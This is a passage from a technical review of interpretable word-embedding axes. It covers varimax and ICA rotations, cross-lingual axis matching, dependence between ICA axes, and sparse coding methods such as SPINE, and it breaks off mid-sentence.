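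Since κ drops out, it shouldn't matter which member of the family one uses. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony on the whitened vectors, and all four scored 1.26. They explain that κ makes almost no difference because the column term hardly varies, but by the algebra above, κ makes no difference. On Park and colleagues' unwhitened vectors, however, factor parsimony did much worse than the others.

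### Why varimax and ICA still score differently

The difference comes only from the choice of top words. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the transformed vectors, and all four treatments are rotations of one another, so any two words are equally far apart in each.

ICA used a different contrast, log cosh, which is much less sensitive to extreme values than the fourth power. The repeated rows could make this difference especially important. A word that makes up 0.1 percent of the text fills about 100 rows, and a typical whitened vector has a length of √300, or about 17.3. An axis that pointed directly at such a word would gain 17.3⁴ · 100/115,058 ≈ 78 in kurtosis from this word alone, compared with a total of 3 for a normal distribution. With log cosh, the same rows would add only about 0.014 to an average that is 0.37 for a normal distribution. Varimax may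 therefore have turned some axes towards single frequent words instead of themes. Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't test this, but running FastICA with kurtosis on the same table would be a simple way to do so.

Varimax may also have had too few words. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that the number of observations must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of factors for varimax to recover the rotation reliably. With 300 factors, that square is 90,000, but the table contains only 30,000 different words. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out constants and assumes independent observations.

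Another possibility is that the varimax program stopped too early. The distance ratio of ICA depended noticeably on how long FastICA ran:

| Maximum number of FastICA iterations | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.55 |

The main comparison also used 10,000 iterations and gave 1.57, so repeating the experiment changes the result by about 0.02. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider these differences very small, but the difference between the first and last rows is almost half the gap between varimax and ICA. They don't give a stopping rule for varimax. The identical scores of the four rotation methods don't prove that the search had finished, because a program takes the same steps for criteria that differ only by a constant.

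The signs of the axes could matter even more, because the test uses the five highest coordinates and so covers only one end of each axis. Yamagiwa and colleagues reversed ICA axes where necessary to make their skewness positive, but they don't mention doing the same for varimax. Skewness is the average cube of the coordinates on a whitened axis, and it is positive when the long tail is at the positive end. A theme that applies to 1 percent of words has a skewness of about 10, so making the skewness positive gives the readable end the highest coordinates.

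If half the varimax axes were left the wrong way round and scored 1.04, like ZCA, the other half would have to score about 1.48 to produce the average of 1.26. Turning every axis the right way would then remove most of ICA's lead. The effect is probably large, since Park and colleagues raised their ratio from 1.477 to 2.004 by choosing the better end of each varimax axis.

However, signs cannot explain the results with ten coordinates, because that test selects coordinates by absolute value. ICA scores 0.37 on analogies in that test and varimax scores 0.18, so the ICA axes are better at concentrating information in a few coordinates. We can't tell how much of this advantage is due to the contrast and how much to the search.

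### Why the 2017 scores are not comparable

Park and colleagues' best rotation, parsimax, had a distance ratio of 1.596, but this isn't directly comparable to ICA's 1.57 because they used cosine distance. If the vectors have length 1, their score corresponds to about 1.26 in straight-line distance, which matches the varimax score on text8. That comparison isn't valid either, because Park and colleagues used about a hundred times as much text and a vocabulary ten times as large, and they didn't whiten their vectors.

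Whitening changes which words are close together, and it costs some accuracy. On text8, the vectors answered 62 percent of analogies correctly without whitening and 54 percent with it, and their average correlation with similarity ratings was 0.48 without and 0.45 with it. It also removes the differences between the rotation methods, which reappear on vectors that are only centred. These are the shares of analogies that the unwhitened vectors answered correctly with ten coordinates:

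| Original axes | PCA | Factor parsimony | Varimax | Quartimax | Parsimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Parsimax is the best of the rotation methods here, as it was for Park and colleagues' skip-gram vectors. ICA still does better, even though its rotation was designed for the whitened vectors. Without whitening, its axes are no longer independent or even uncorrelated. Yamagiwa and colleagues report no distance ratios for unwhitened vectors, so parsimax and ICA can't be compared in the original space, which would be the most useful comparison with the 2017 results.

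It is also unclear whether they scaled the vectors to length 1 for the intruder test, as they did for their word lists. Scaling can change which words rank highest on an axis. For example, a word with a coordinate of 8 and a length of 20 ranks above one with a coordinate of 6 and a length of 8, but scaling changes the coordinates to 0.4 and 0.75, which reverses the order. The second word is the better example of the axis's theme because most of its length lies along that axis. In a later experiment with GloVe vectors, the same researchers found that scaling raised the scores of both PCA and ICA.

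### Splitting a cosine by axis

That experiment comes from Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, which uses ICA axes to explain why two words are similar. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is their inner product:

cos(v, w) = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_d w_d

The cosine similarity of two unit-length word vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates on any set of perpendicular axes, but the individual products are only informative if the axes are readable. On ICA axes, each product measures how much of the similarity comes from one theme. The vectors are centred and whitened, so these cosines differ from those of the original vectors.

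For example, the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors of "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 after whitening. On an axis whose top words include "infrared", "sunlight" and "glow", "ultraviolet" has a coordinate of 0.535 and "light" has 0.554. The product of these coordinates is 0.296, which is 61 percent of the cosine.

| Axis | Product |
|---|---|
| Spectrum | 0.296 |
| Chemistry | 0.03 |
| Function words | 0.02 |
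| Boxing | 0.01 |
| Police | 0.01 |
| The other 295 axes together | about 0.12 |
| Total | 0.485 |

"Light" has a coordinate of 0.23 on the boxing axis, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. "Ultraviolet" has almost nothing to do with boxing, so the product of their coordinates on that axis is tiny. The products therefore show the shared meaning more clearly than either word's own coordinates do, but about a quarter of the cosine similarity comes from hundreds of small products that nobody would read one by one. On PCA axes, the five largest products are only about 0.02 each, and the other 295 axes supply most of the cosine similarity.

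The product of two words' coordinates on an axis can also be negative. "Woman" and "man" have a cosine of 0.679 but opposite signs on an axis whose top words are "her", "wife", "mother", "daughter" and "actress". Setting the coordinate of "woman" on this axis to zero raises the inner product with "man" to 0.720. It also removes "mother", "wife" and "daughter" from the ten words closest to "woman", and the words that replace them include "boy", "teenager" and "victim".

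Yamagiwa and colleagues also propose a significance test for deciding which products to interpret. For random directions in 300 dimensions, the products have a standard deviation of 1/300, so 0.296 is nearly 90 standard deviations from zero. Its p-value is about 3 · 10⁻³⁸ after correction for testing 300 axes. We shouldn't take such p-values literally, because the test assumes that coordinates are normally distributed. ICA selects axes on which they aren't, so large values are far more common than the test assumes. The test can also give inconsistent results. For example, the chemistry axis is significant for the pair "ultraviolet" and "light", but not for "light" alone.

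To check whether a few products are usually enough, they repeated the standard tests on eight sets of similarity ratings and 30 analogy tasks, keeping only the largest products for each pair of words. This time, an analogy counted as solved only if the nearest word was the correct answer.

| Products kept | Similarity, PCA | Similarity, ICA | Analogies, PCA | Analogies, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
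| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Five ICA products retain about three quarters of the similarity score but less than a quarter of the analogy score. Analogies require finding the right word among 400,000, so small terms that barely affect a similarity rating can change the answer.

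The sum of the ten largest products correlates with the full cosine at 0.876 for ICA and 0.761 for PCA. Since PCA also does fairly well, much of this agreement comes from selecting the largest products for each pair, and only the difference between the two figures is due to ICA. With 100 products, the correlations are 0.979 and 0.982, so the choice of axes makes little difference.

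## Whether independent axes recur and how independent they are

ICA finds axes with clear themes in SGNS vectors, but a theme can be specific to one text, like the axis for people called David. An axis that reflects something more general should also appear in vectors trained on other texts, in other languages or by other methods. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for such axes in their 2023 study, which also compared PCA, varimax and ICA.

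### Matching axes across languages

They took published fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each set trained separately on text in one language. FastText is the successor to word2vec that Zobnin also used. It has a skip-gram mode and a CBOW mode, and they don't say which one produced these vectors. They identify only their text8 vectors as SGNS.

They kept 50,000 words per language and ran ICA on each language separately, which gave 300 axes each time. ICA returns its axes in no particular order, so they used a bilingual dictionary to match axes across languages. For English and Spanish, the dictionary supplied 11,965 translation pairs. Each pair has a coordinate on every English axis and every Spanish axis, so any English axis can be correlated with any Spanish axis over the pairs. They matched the two axes with the highest of the 90,000 correlations,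 set them aside, and repeated this with the remaining axes.

Picking the largest of 90,000 correlations will produce a match even in unrelated data, but with 12,000 pairs made from 5,000 different English words, that correlation should be only about 0.05 by chance, or somewhat more if a few extreme words dominate. PCA axes matched in the same way are a better control. ICA axes correlated clearly with their partners and hardly at all with other axes, while PCA axes correlated less with their partners and more with the others. The best-matched ICA axes had themes such as first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals.

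Yamagiwa and colleagues call the axes nearly universal, but their heat maps show only the 100 best-matched axes, which is weak evidence about the other 200. The languages also differ in how far their axes are from a normal distribution. The median excess kurtosis was 30 for English and 12 for Chinese, and it isn't clear whether the languages or the training caused the difference.

### BERT and image models

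Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran news sentences through BERT and collected 100,000 token vectors, each with 768 dimensions. They matched the ICA axes of these vectors with those of the English fastText vectors. The matches were again clearer than for PCA, and the matched axes had themes such as first names, verbs and numbers. On the axis for ships and the sea, "shore" had a high value in two sentences about land beside water and a value near zero in a sentence with the phrase "shore up". SGNS can't make this distinction because it has only one vector for "shore".

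Musil and Mareček had found that most of BERT's components grouped words by a shared word piece. Both results can be true, because 468 of BERT's 768 axes had no match among the 300 fastText axes. The matching also used only tokens that are words in the fastText vocabulary, which excluded most word pieces.

The image comparison used five image models and 100,000 photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. The shared photographs allowed axes to be compared between image models, and the class names allowed them to be compared with word axes. Matching by class name is crude, since a photograph of a king snake counts as an example of both "king" and "snake". Still, an image axis with high values for pictures of bottles and beer matched a word axis with high values for "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

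The ViT-Base model had learned to pair images with text, so some agreement with word vectors is expected. Yamagiwa and colleagues find it more notable that two other models, ResMLP and Swin, also matched well. If those two had learned to recognise ImageNet's classes, as such models usually do, the shared labels could explain part of the agreement between them.

A more direct test for SGNS would be to train it twice, on the same text or on two different ones, and match the ICA axes from the two runs. Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't do this, so their evidence that the axes recur comes from related methods.

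### Why linear distortion leaves ICA unharmed

ICA finds the same axes even if an invertible matrix has transformed the word vectors, a change that the SGNS loss allows.

To see why, let W be the centred matrix of word vectors, with one row for each of n words, and let Σ = WᵀW/n be its covariance matrix. Whitening gives Z = WΣ^(−1/2). Now multiply W by any invertible matrix B. The covariance matrix becomes Σ′ = BᵀΣB, and whitening gives

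Z′ = WBΣ′^(−1/2) = ZR, with R = Σ^(1/2)BΣ′^(−1/2)

The matrix R is orthogonal, since

RᵀR = Σ′^(−1/2) · BᵀΣB · Σ′^(−1/2) = Σ′^(−1/2) · Σ′ · Σ′^(−1/2)

which is the identity matrix. Whitening has therefore reduced the distortion B to a rotation R.

ICA then searches for the orthogonal matrix U that makes the coordinates Z′U as far from normal as possible. Since Z′U = Z(RU), and RU runs through all orthogonal matrices as U does, ICA searches the same sets of coordinates as before. The best set is therefore the same, except for the order and signs of the axes.

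For example, suppose four words are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and we add each word's second coordinate to its first. The third word moves to (1, 1), only 45 degrees from the first word. After whitening, the first and third words are at right angles again and all four words have length 1.41, as if we had whitened the original vectors.

If the vectors use all their dimensions, the ICA coordinates depend only on the table of inner products. This is an advantage over PCA and varimax, but it follows from algebra and would hold even if none of the axes meant anything.

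### Translating words with matched axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the matched axes to translate words. If matched axes have the same theme, an English word and its translation should have similar coordinates, so the translation should be the nearest of the 50,000 words in the other language. They tested 1,500 English words each for Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian.

For comparison, they used two supervised methods, which use dictionary pairs to learn a matrix that maps English vectors onto those of the other language. Orthogonal alignment allows only rotations and reflections, while least squares allows any matrix. They then rotated and stretched each language's vectors with a different random matrix and repeated the test. They did all this with both the 157-language collection used above and MUSE, a second set of fastText vectors whose languages had already been aligned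 with one another.

| Method | 157 languages, original | 157 languages, distorted | MUSE, original | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Orthogonal alignment | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

The numbers are the percentages of words translated correctly, averaged over the five languages. As the algebra predicts, distortion hardly changes the averages for ICA. (For Spanish in the first set, accuracy did fall from 27.20 to 22.73 percent, perhaps because FastICA stopped at a slightly different solution.)

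On the original vectors, ICA translated less than a quarter as many words as orthogonal alignment in the first set, and just over half as many in MUSE. Yamagiwa and colleagues' conclusion that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines" therefore isn't true for those vectors. After distortion, ICA did as well as orthogonal alignment in the first set and more than twice as well in MUSE, but only because orthogonal alignment translated far fewer words than before, since a rotation can't undo the stretching. Least squares did better than ICA even on the distorted vectors, translating three times as many words in the first set.

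Least squares also lost accuracy, although it can use any matrix. This is probably because it still had to find the nearest word in a space where distortion had changed the distances. Orthogonal alignment's high scores on the original vectors suggest that ordinary training produces little distortion between languages. ICA's resistance to distortion therefore helps less in practice than the distorted columns suggest.

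ICA is also partly supervised here. It finds the axes in each language without a dictionary, but uses one to match them across languages. This matching only pairs up the 300 axes, while orthogonal alignment uses the dictionary to set 44,850 free parameters. Random guessing among 50,000 words would be right 0.002 percent of the time, and PCA with the same matching never exceeded 3 percent. ICA's accuracies of 19 and 43 percent are therefore good evidence that many of its axes correspond across languages, though not that they are the same.

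Yamagiwa and colleagues' own results contradict their view that ICA did better on MUSE because its languages were already aligned. When the random matrices destroyed the alignment, ICA's score stayed at 43 percent. Linear distortions don't affect ICA, so a linear alignment couldn't have helped it. The two sets must differ in some other way, such as the text or the training method.

### How much dependence remains

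Axes can recur without being independent of one another. ICA makes them as independent as it can, but some dependence may remain. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured how much remains for SGNS. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8 with the same settings as the 2023 study and kept the full vocabulary of 253,854 words.

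Each word has coordinates a and b on two ICA axes. Whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, so the mean of ab over all words is 0, and scales them so that a² and b² each have a mean of 1. If the axes are independent, the mean of a²b² is the product of those two means, which is also 1. Any other value shows that they are dependent.

Suppose two themes each apply to 1 percent of words. A word's coordinate on a theme's axis is 10 or −10 if the theme applies to it and 0 otherwise. Let a and b be a word's coordinates on the two axes. If the themes are independent, one word in 10,000 belongs to both, and the mean of a²b² is 10,000 · 0.0001 = 1. If twice as many words belong to both, the mean is 2. This extra overlap changes the mean of ab by at most 0.01, which slight shifts in the other coordinates can cancel. Two axes can therefore be exactly uncorrelated and still share far more words than they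 would by chance.

Many of the axes do. These are some of the most dependent pairs, followed by two that are nearly independent by this measure:

| Top words on one axis | Top words on the other | Mean of a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins, rna | acid, hydrogen, acids | 2.32 |
| blood, organs, liver | disorder, mental, disorders | 2.12 |
| greek, greece, athens | goddess, gods, deity | 2.00 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | beer, beers, ale | 1.93 |
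| dishes, sauce, fried | statesman, astronomer, philosopher | 0.99 |
| cpu, microprocessor, processor | population, median, estimated | 0.98 |

The words that contribute most to the first value, such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose", belong to both genetics and chemistry. For the Greek pair, they are names such as "Demeter" and "Hera". In both cases, the six largest contributions make up only about 5 percent of the excess over 1, so the dependence comes from many words rather than a few extreme ones.

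Oyama and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to check whether dependent axes generally have related themes. For each of the 100 most skewed axes, they gave the model the axis's top five words and asked which of two other axes was more closely related. One was the axis most dependent on it, and the other was chosen at random from the least dependent 30 percent. The model chose the dependent axis in 69 percent of cases and the random one in 27 percent. When they replaced the most dependent axis with the fifth most dependent, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 percent. With only 100 axes, this second difference could be due to chance.

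Besides shared themes, differences in vector length can make axes dependent, because longer vectors tend to have larger squared coordinates on every axis. For instance, if half the words have a squared length of 1.5 times the average and the other half 0.5 times, the mean of a²b² is 1.25 even for axes that are otherwise independent. This would raise all pairs alike, so it can't explain the specific link between genetics and chemistry, but it makes small excesses over 1 hard to interpret. A mean of exactly 1 doesn't prove independence, since two axes can be dependent in ways that leave it unchanged.

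One of the axes seems to track frequency instead of a theme. Its top words are "s", "and", "was", "in" and "by", and words' coordinates on it correlate strongly with their frequency. The 2023 study found no pronounced effect of frequency on its ICA axes, but it used fewer words and counted frequent ones many times.

### What the name "independent component" still means

If word vectors were mixtures of independent features and ICA had recovered them, the mean of a²b² would be close to 1 for every pair of axes. Since it is about 2 for some pairs, either no such features exist or FastICA failed to find them. The first explanation is more likely, because topics overlap. A word about genetics is more likely than other words to be about chemistry, and rotating the axes cannot remove that dependence.

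"Independent component" therefore describes the method's goal, and the axes it returns are only the least dependent ones it could find. This also weakens the theoretical case for them, because without independent features they are only the best solution under a particular measure, such as log cosh, and another measure could give different axes. Treating them as more than that requires evidence, such as how well they match across languages.

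The overlap makes the axes only slightly harder to interpret, since each can still have a clear theme and "ribose" can still combine two of them. But a word's coordinates aren't separate pieces of evidence, and 300 axes don't necessarily represent 300 unrelated concepts.

### Ordering and merging related axes

The leftover dependence shows which axes belong together. Oyama and colleagues took the 150 most readable axes, as measured by a version of the distance ratio, and connected them in a tree, choosing the links that gave the highest total dependence. One branch joins "license", "windows" and "cpu", and another joins "spacecraft", "aircraft" and "ship". Because a tree must connect every axis, it also links axes that are not closely related to any other.

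They then used such a tree to group all 300 axes and replaced each group with its average. With 20 groups, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for random groups of ICA axes. With 100 groups, the correlations were closer, at 0.31 and 0.29.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, arrange the axes in a circle instead. They represent each axis by the average vector of its top 100 words, scaled to length 1, and look for the order that maximises the total cosine between neighbouring axes, which is a travelling salesman problem with axes as the cities. Their main experiments use GloVe vectors, not SGNS.

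The resulting order runs, for example, from colours to light, space, aeroplanes, ships, storms, weather and plants. Neighbouring axes had an average cosine of 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the axes were sorted by skewness. This difference is expected, because the method maximises that cosine. Four GPT models provided more independent evidence, as they judged neighbouring axes to be related more often in the tour than in the skewness order. But each axis has only two neighbours on a circle, so some related axes end up far apart.

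Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira also merged neighbouring axes into a weighted sum, with more weight on skewed axes, and compared the result with keeping only some of the PCA or ICA axes:

| Method | Similarity, 20 dimensions | Similarity, 100 dimensions | Analogies, 20 dimensions | Analogies, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, largest variance | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| ICA, largest skewness | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
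| Merged ICA axes | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The merged axes do much better on similarity at 20 dimensions, but they use all 300 original axes, while the other two methods discard 280 of them. A test in *SCDTour* (Aida and Bollegala, 2025), which applied PCA to GloVe vectors after ICA, suggests that this difference matters a great deal. If ICA has whitened the vectors, all directions have the same variance, so PCA can only return more or less arbitrary mixtures of the axes. These mixtures scored 0.39 on similarity at 20 dimensions and 0.53 at 100, almost the same as the merged axes. On analogies, merging related axes did slightly better, scoring 0.46 against 0.40 at 100 dimensions.

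The main experiments in *SCDTour* use SGNS to detect changes in word meaning. Aida and Bollegala trained 200-dimensional vectors on American texts from the 1810s to 1860s and from the 1960s to 2010s, about 6.5 million words each. They ordered the ICA axes as in Axis Tour but also considered each axis's importance, measured by how much worse change detection is without it. With moderate weight on importance, the merged axes ranked words by degree of change more accurately than PCA or ICA did at 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. However, the benchmark has only 37 target words, and importance is measured on the same task, so some of the gain may come from fitting those words.

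Merging preserved readable themes, though not when the axes were reduced to five. In intruder tests with three small language models, the merged axes did about as well as ordinary ICA axes. At 20 dimensions, the axis on which "graft" scored highest had "pear", "vine" and "tree" among its top words in the older texts and "respiratory", "chronic" and "infection" in the newer ones, which fits the word's shift from gardening to surgery. At five dimensions, no method produced coherent lists, and one of the axes for "graft" had "laboratory", "deduce", "imaginary", "varmint" and "jury". Each merged axis then combines 40 of the original 200, probably far more than any one theme can connect.

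## Sparse codes with more directions than dimensions

Five merged axes were clearly too few, and even 300 may not be enough, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words can easily involve more than 300 concepts. PCA, varimax and standard ICA return at most one axis per dimension, so at most 300 here. A word's coordinates on 300 linearly independent axes determine its vector, and therefore its coordinate on any other direction.

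If there are more concepts than axes, some axes must mix several concepts. This could be why Musil and Mareček's annotator found no theme for 119 of 512 components, although noise would also explain it.

Sparse coding can use more directions than the embedding has dimensions, because it represents each word vector as a sum of only a few directions from a longer list, called the dictionary. Different words can use different directions, so the dictionary can have thousands of entries.

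### How sparse coding works

Let xᵢ be the vector of word i, let the columns of D be the directions in the dictionary, and let aᵢ contain the word's coefficients, one per direction. Sparse coding looks for the D and aᵢ that minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ ‖D‖²

The first term measures how far the sums are from the original vectors. The second adds up the absolute values of all coefficients, and minimizing it pushes most of them to exactly zero. The third keeps the directions short. Without it, a program could double the length of every direction and halve every coefficient, which would halve the second term without changing any of the sums. Programs usually alternate between finding the best coefficients for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current coefficients.

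Three directions in two dimensions are enough for an example:

A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (0.5, 0.87), A₃ = (−0.5, 0.87)

Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, along lines 60 degrees apart, and every word lies on one of these lines. The words are divided equally among the lines and between the two sides of the origin. The dictionary then needs only one coefficient for each word, but no pair of axes can represent every word this way. ICA's axes are perpendicular after whitening, so at most one of them can follow a line. Kurtosis is also the same in every direction, so varimax and kurtosis-based ICA cannot single out any axis.

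But the longer list makes the coefficients ambiguous. Since A₂ = A₁ + A₃, a word at 2A₂ = (1, 1.73) is also at 2A₁ + 2A₃. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first. The penalty also shrinks the coefficient. With λ = 1 and directions of length 1, the best coefficient is 1.5 instead of 2, so even with a perfect dictionary the code reconstructs (0.75, 1.30) instead of (1, 1.73).

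### The first sparse word vectors

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied this method to four published sets of word vectors. They chose the dictionary size and the penalty based on results on WordSim-353, but required at least 90 percent of the coefficients to be zero. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Original vectors | Dimensions | Directions in the dictionary | Share of zeros | Nonzero coefficients per word |
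|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 |
| word2vec, Google News | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 |

For the two larger sets, the code is sparse only relative to its length, because describing a word with 240 nonzero coefficients is hardly simpler than describing it with 300 coordinates.

*Word Equations* (2020) shows what shorter codes look like by listing complete codes for 25 randomly chosen words. The code for "carbon" has 20 terms, starting with 0.79 "nitrogen", −0.38 "capitalization" and 0.30 "fossil". The code for "reefs" starts with 0.68 "islands" but also contains −0.025 "demon" and −0.0041 "witches". The terms with large coefficients make sense, but those with small coefficients seem to be there only to improve the fit.

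Faruqui and colleagues also ran a word intrusion test. They took the 25 axes with the greatest variance from each set of vectors and showed three judges the top four words on each axis, plus an intruder. The judges found the intruder in 57 percent of cases for the original vectors and 71 percent for the sparse ones, compared with 20 percent for guessing. These figures pool all four sets, so they don't show how much the word2vec vectors improved.

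The choice of axes may have favoured the sparse vectors if directions with more variance are easier to read. The test used 25 axes, which is half of a 50-dimensional original set but less than 1 percent of a sparse dictionary with 3,000 directions.

The sparse vectors did better than the originals on all the text classification tasks. For the Google News vectors, accuracy at classifying questions rose from 77.8 to 81.2 percent. But the correlation with similarity ratings on SimLex-999 fell from 0.436 to 0.417.

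### Whether the Google News vectors count as skip-gram

Faruqui and colleagues call the Google News vectors skip-gram, but this is probably wrong. Cultural Cartography's documentation page for these vectors, *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, quotes Mikolov as saying he trained them with CBOW. The training command on the same page also selects CBOW, with three noise words per real pair.

The results may still carry over to SGNS. CBOW scores a word against the average of its neighbours' vectors, so its objective, like that of SGNS, depends only on inner products. Its original coordinates should therefore be just as arbitrary.

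İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020), in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, argue that CBOW and skip-gram make very similar changes to the vectors. They trace CBOW's reputation for worse results to a bug in the standard programs, which fail to divide the update of each neighbour's vector by the number of neighbours. On five similarity and analogy tests, their corrected CBOW averaged 68.9, compared with 66.0 for skip-gram and 64.7 for CBOW with the bug. The published Google vectors were presumably trained with this bug, so they are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for SGNS vectors.

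Park and colleagues made the main comparison that certainly used SGNS vectors. In it, sparse overcomplete vectors had a lower distance ratio than the original vectors, but the ratio is biased against sparse vectors.

### Words with several senses

The word "tie" can mean an article of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that its single vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have if each had its own spelling:

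v(tie) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v(tie₁) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v(tie₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur. If "tie" refers to clothing in 70 percent of cases and to a match in 30 percent, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

The derivation assumes that each window of text has a topic vector, and that words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to occur in the window. Under this assumption, the same linear transformation maps every word's average context to its vector. The average context of "tie" is a weighted average of its contexts as clothing and as a drawn match. Linear transformations preserve weighted averages, so the vector for "tie" is a weighted average of the vectors its two senses would have as separate words.

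To test the assumption, Arora and colleagues fitted the transformation on two thirds of the words and predicted the GloVe vectors of the rest from their contexts. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was about 0.95, compared with 0.58 without the transformation. They report similar results for word2vec.

They also created artificial words with two senses by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new word throughout Wikipedia. They then compared each new word's vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, the cosine was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs but 0.77 with 30,000, so the formula becomes less accurate when much of the vocabulary is ambiguous.

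The theory also requires word vectors to be spread fairly evenly around the origin. SGNS vectors lie in a cone instead, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them, at least before centring.

Any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore use sparse coding to split all the word vectors at once, with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions that they call atoms of discourse. They set a maximum number of nonzero coefficients per word instead of using a penalty. The dictionary is much smaller than the vocabulary, so many words have to share each atom. If "shoe" and "jacket" already use a clothing atom, "tie" can use it too, which connects its clothing sense to related words.

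On standard tests of finding word senses, this method was competitive with earlier methods that train a separate vector for each sense. Rare senses are probably the hardest to recover. A sense that accounts for 2 percent of a word's occurrences has a weight of only 0.02, so it is easily lost in the reconstruction error.

### A sparse autoencoder for words

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each word. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network that calculates the coefficients directly:

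z = f(xW + b) and x̂ = zD + c

The first step turns the word vector x into activations z, one for each unit of the network. The second adds up the units' directions, now the rows of D, to reconstruct x. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used a function f that sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so activations can't be negative and only the positive end of each unit needs interpreting.

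Their loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first applies to any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty without being sparse, by having an activation of 0.15 for every word. The second penalty is therefore z(1 − z), where z is a unit's activation, summed over all units and averaged over words. It is zero only when every activation is 0 or 1. Over four words, a unit with activations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a total penalty of 1, while a unit with activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 has none, although their average activation is the same.

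Subramanian and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 units on 15,000 frequent words, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and the Google News vectors. For the word intrusion test, they drew 300 units at random and showed the top four words of each with an intruder to three workers on Mechanical Turk. The majority answer counted. They tested the original axes and Faruqui's method in the same way, with 1,000 directions for the latter. These are the percentages of intruders found:

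| Vectors | Original axes | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec, Google News | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

The original axes score only slightly above the 20 percent expected from guessing. SPINE's lead over Faruqui's method is partly due to how each was set up. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of whether top words belong together. They ran Faruqui's method with settings that Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for word similarity, and with a third of its original number of directions.

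If people always found the intruder for a readable unit and guessed for the others, a score of 74.8 percent would mean about 690 of the 1,000 units were readable. That is more than twice the number of dimensions, so no rotation could produce that many axes. But some of these units may be near-duplicates, which the intruder test can't detect. In the GloVe version, for example, "mathematics" activates one unit whose top words are "sciences", "honorary", "faculty", "chemistry" and "bachelor", and another whose top words are "university", "professor", "graduate", "degree" and "bachelor".

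SPINE also separates some word senses. In the word2vec version, the units that "remote" activates most include one whose top words are "villages", "hamlet" and "huts", and another whose top words are "button", "click" and "keyboard".

These gains came with some loss of accuracy. For the Google News vectors, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.684 to 0.628 on the WordSim-353 pairs whose words were both in the vocabulary. Results on classification tasks were mixed.

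Each unit's top words were less coherent with 500 units and more coherent with 2,000 or more, but accuracy on other tasks fell severely at the larger sizes. Subramanian and colleagues point out that in the extreme case each word would have its own unit, which would be perfectly readable but useless for comparing words. The number of readable directions therefore depends partly on the chosen dictionary size and can't be taken as a count of the concepts in the vectors.

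### Whether the directions are unique

In the two-dimensional example, a word at (1.5, 0.87) can be written as either A₁ + A₂ or 2A₁ + A₃. Both codes are exact and use two directions. The penalty on absolute values is lower for the first, but a limit on the number of directions, like the one Arora and colleagues used, would allow either.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, rely on a classical condition that rules out such cases. If a dictionary is known, an exact code with k nonzero coefficients is the only one that sparse as long as the cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign, is below

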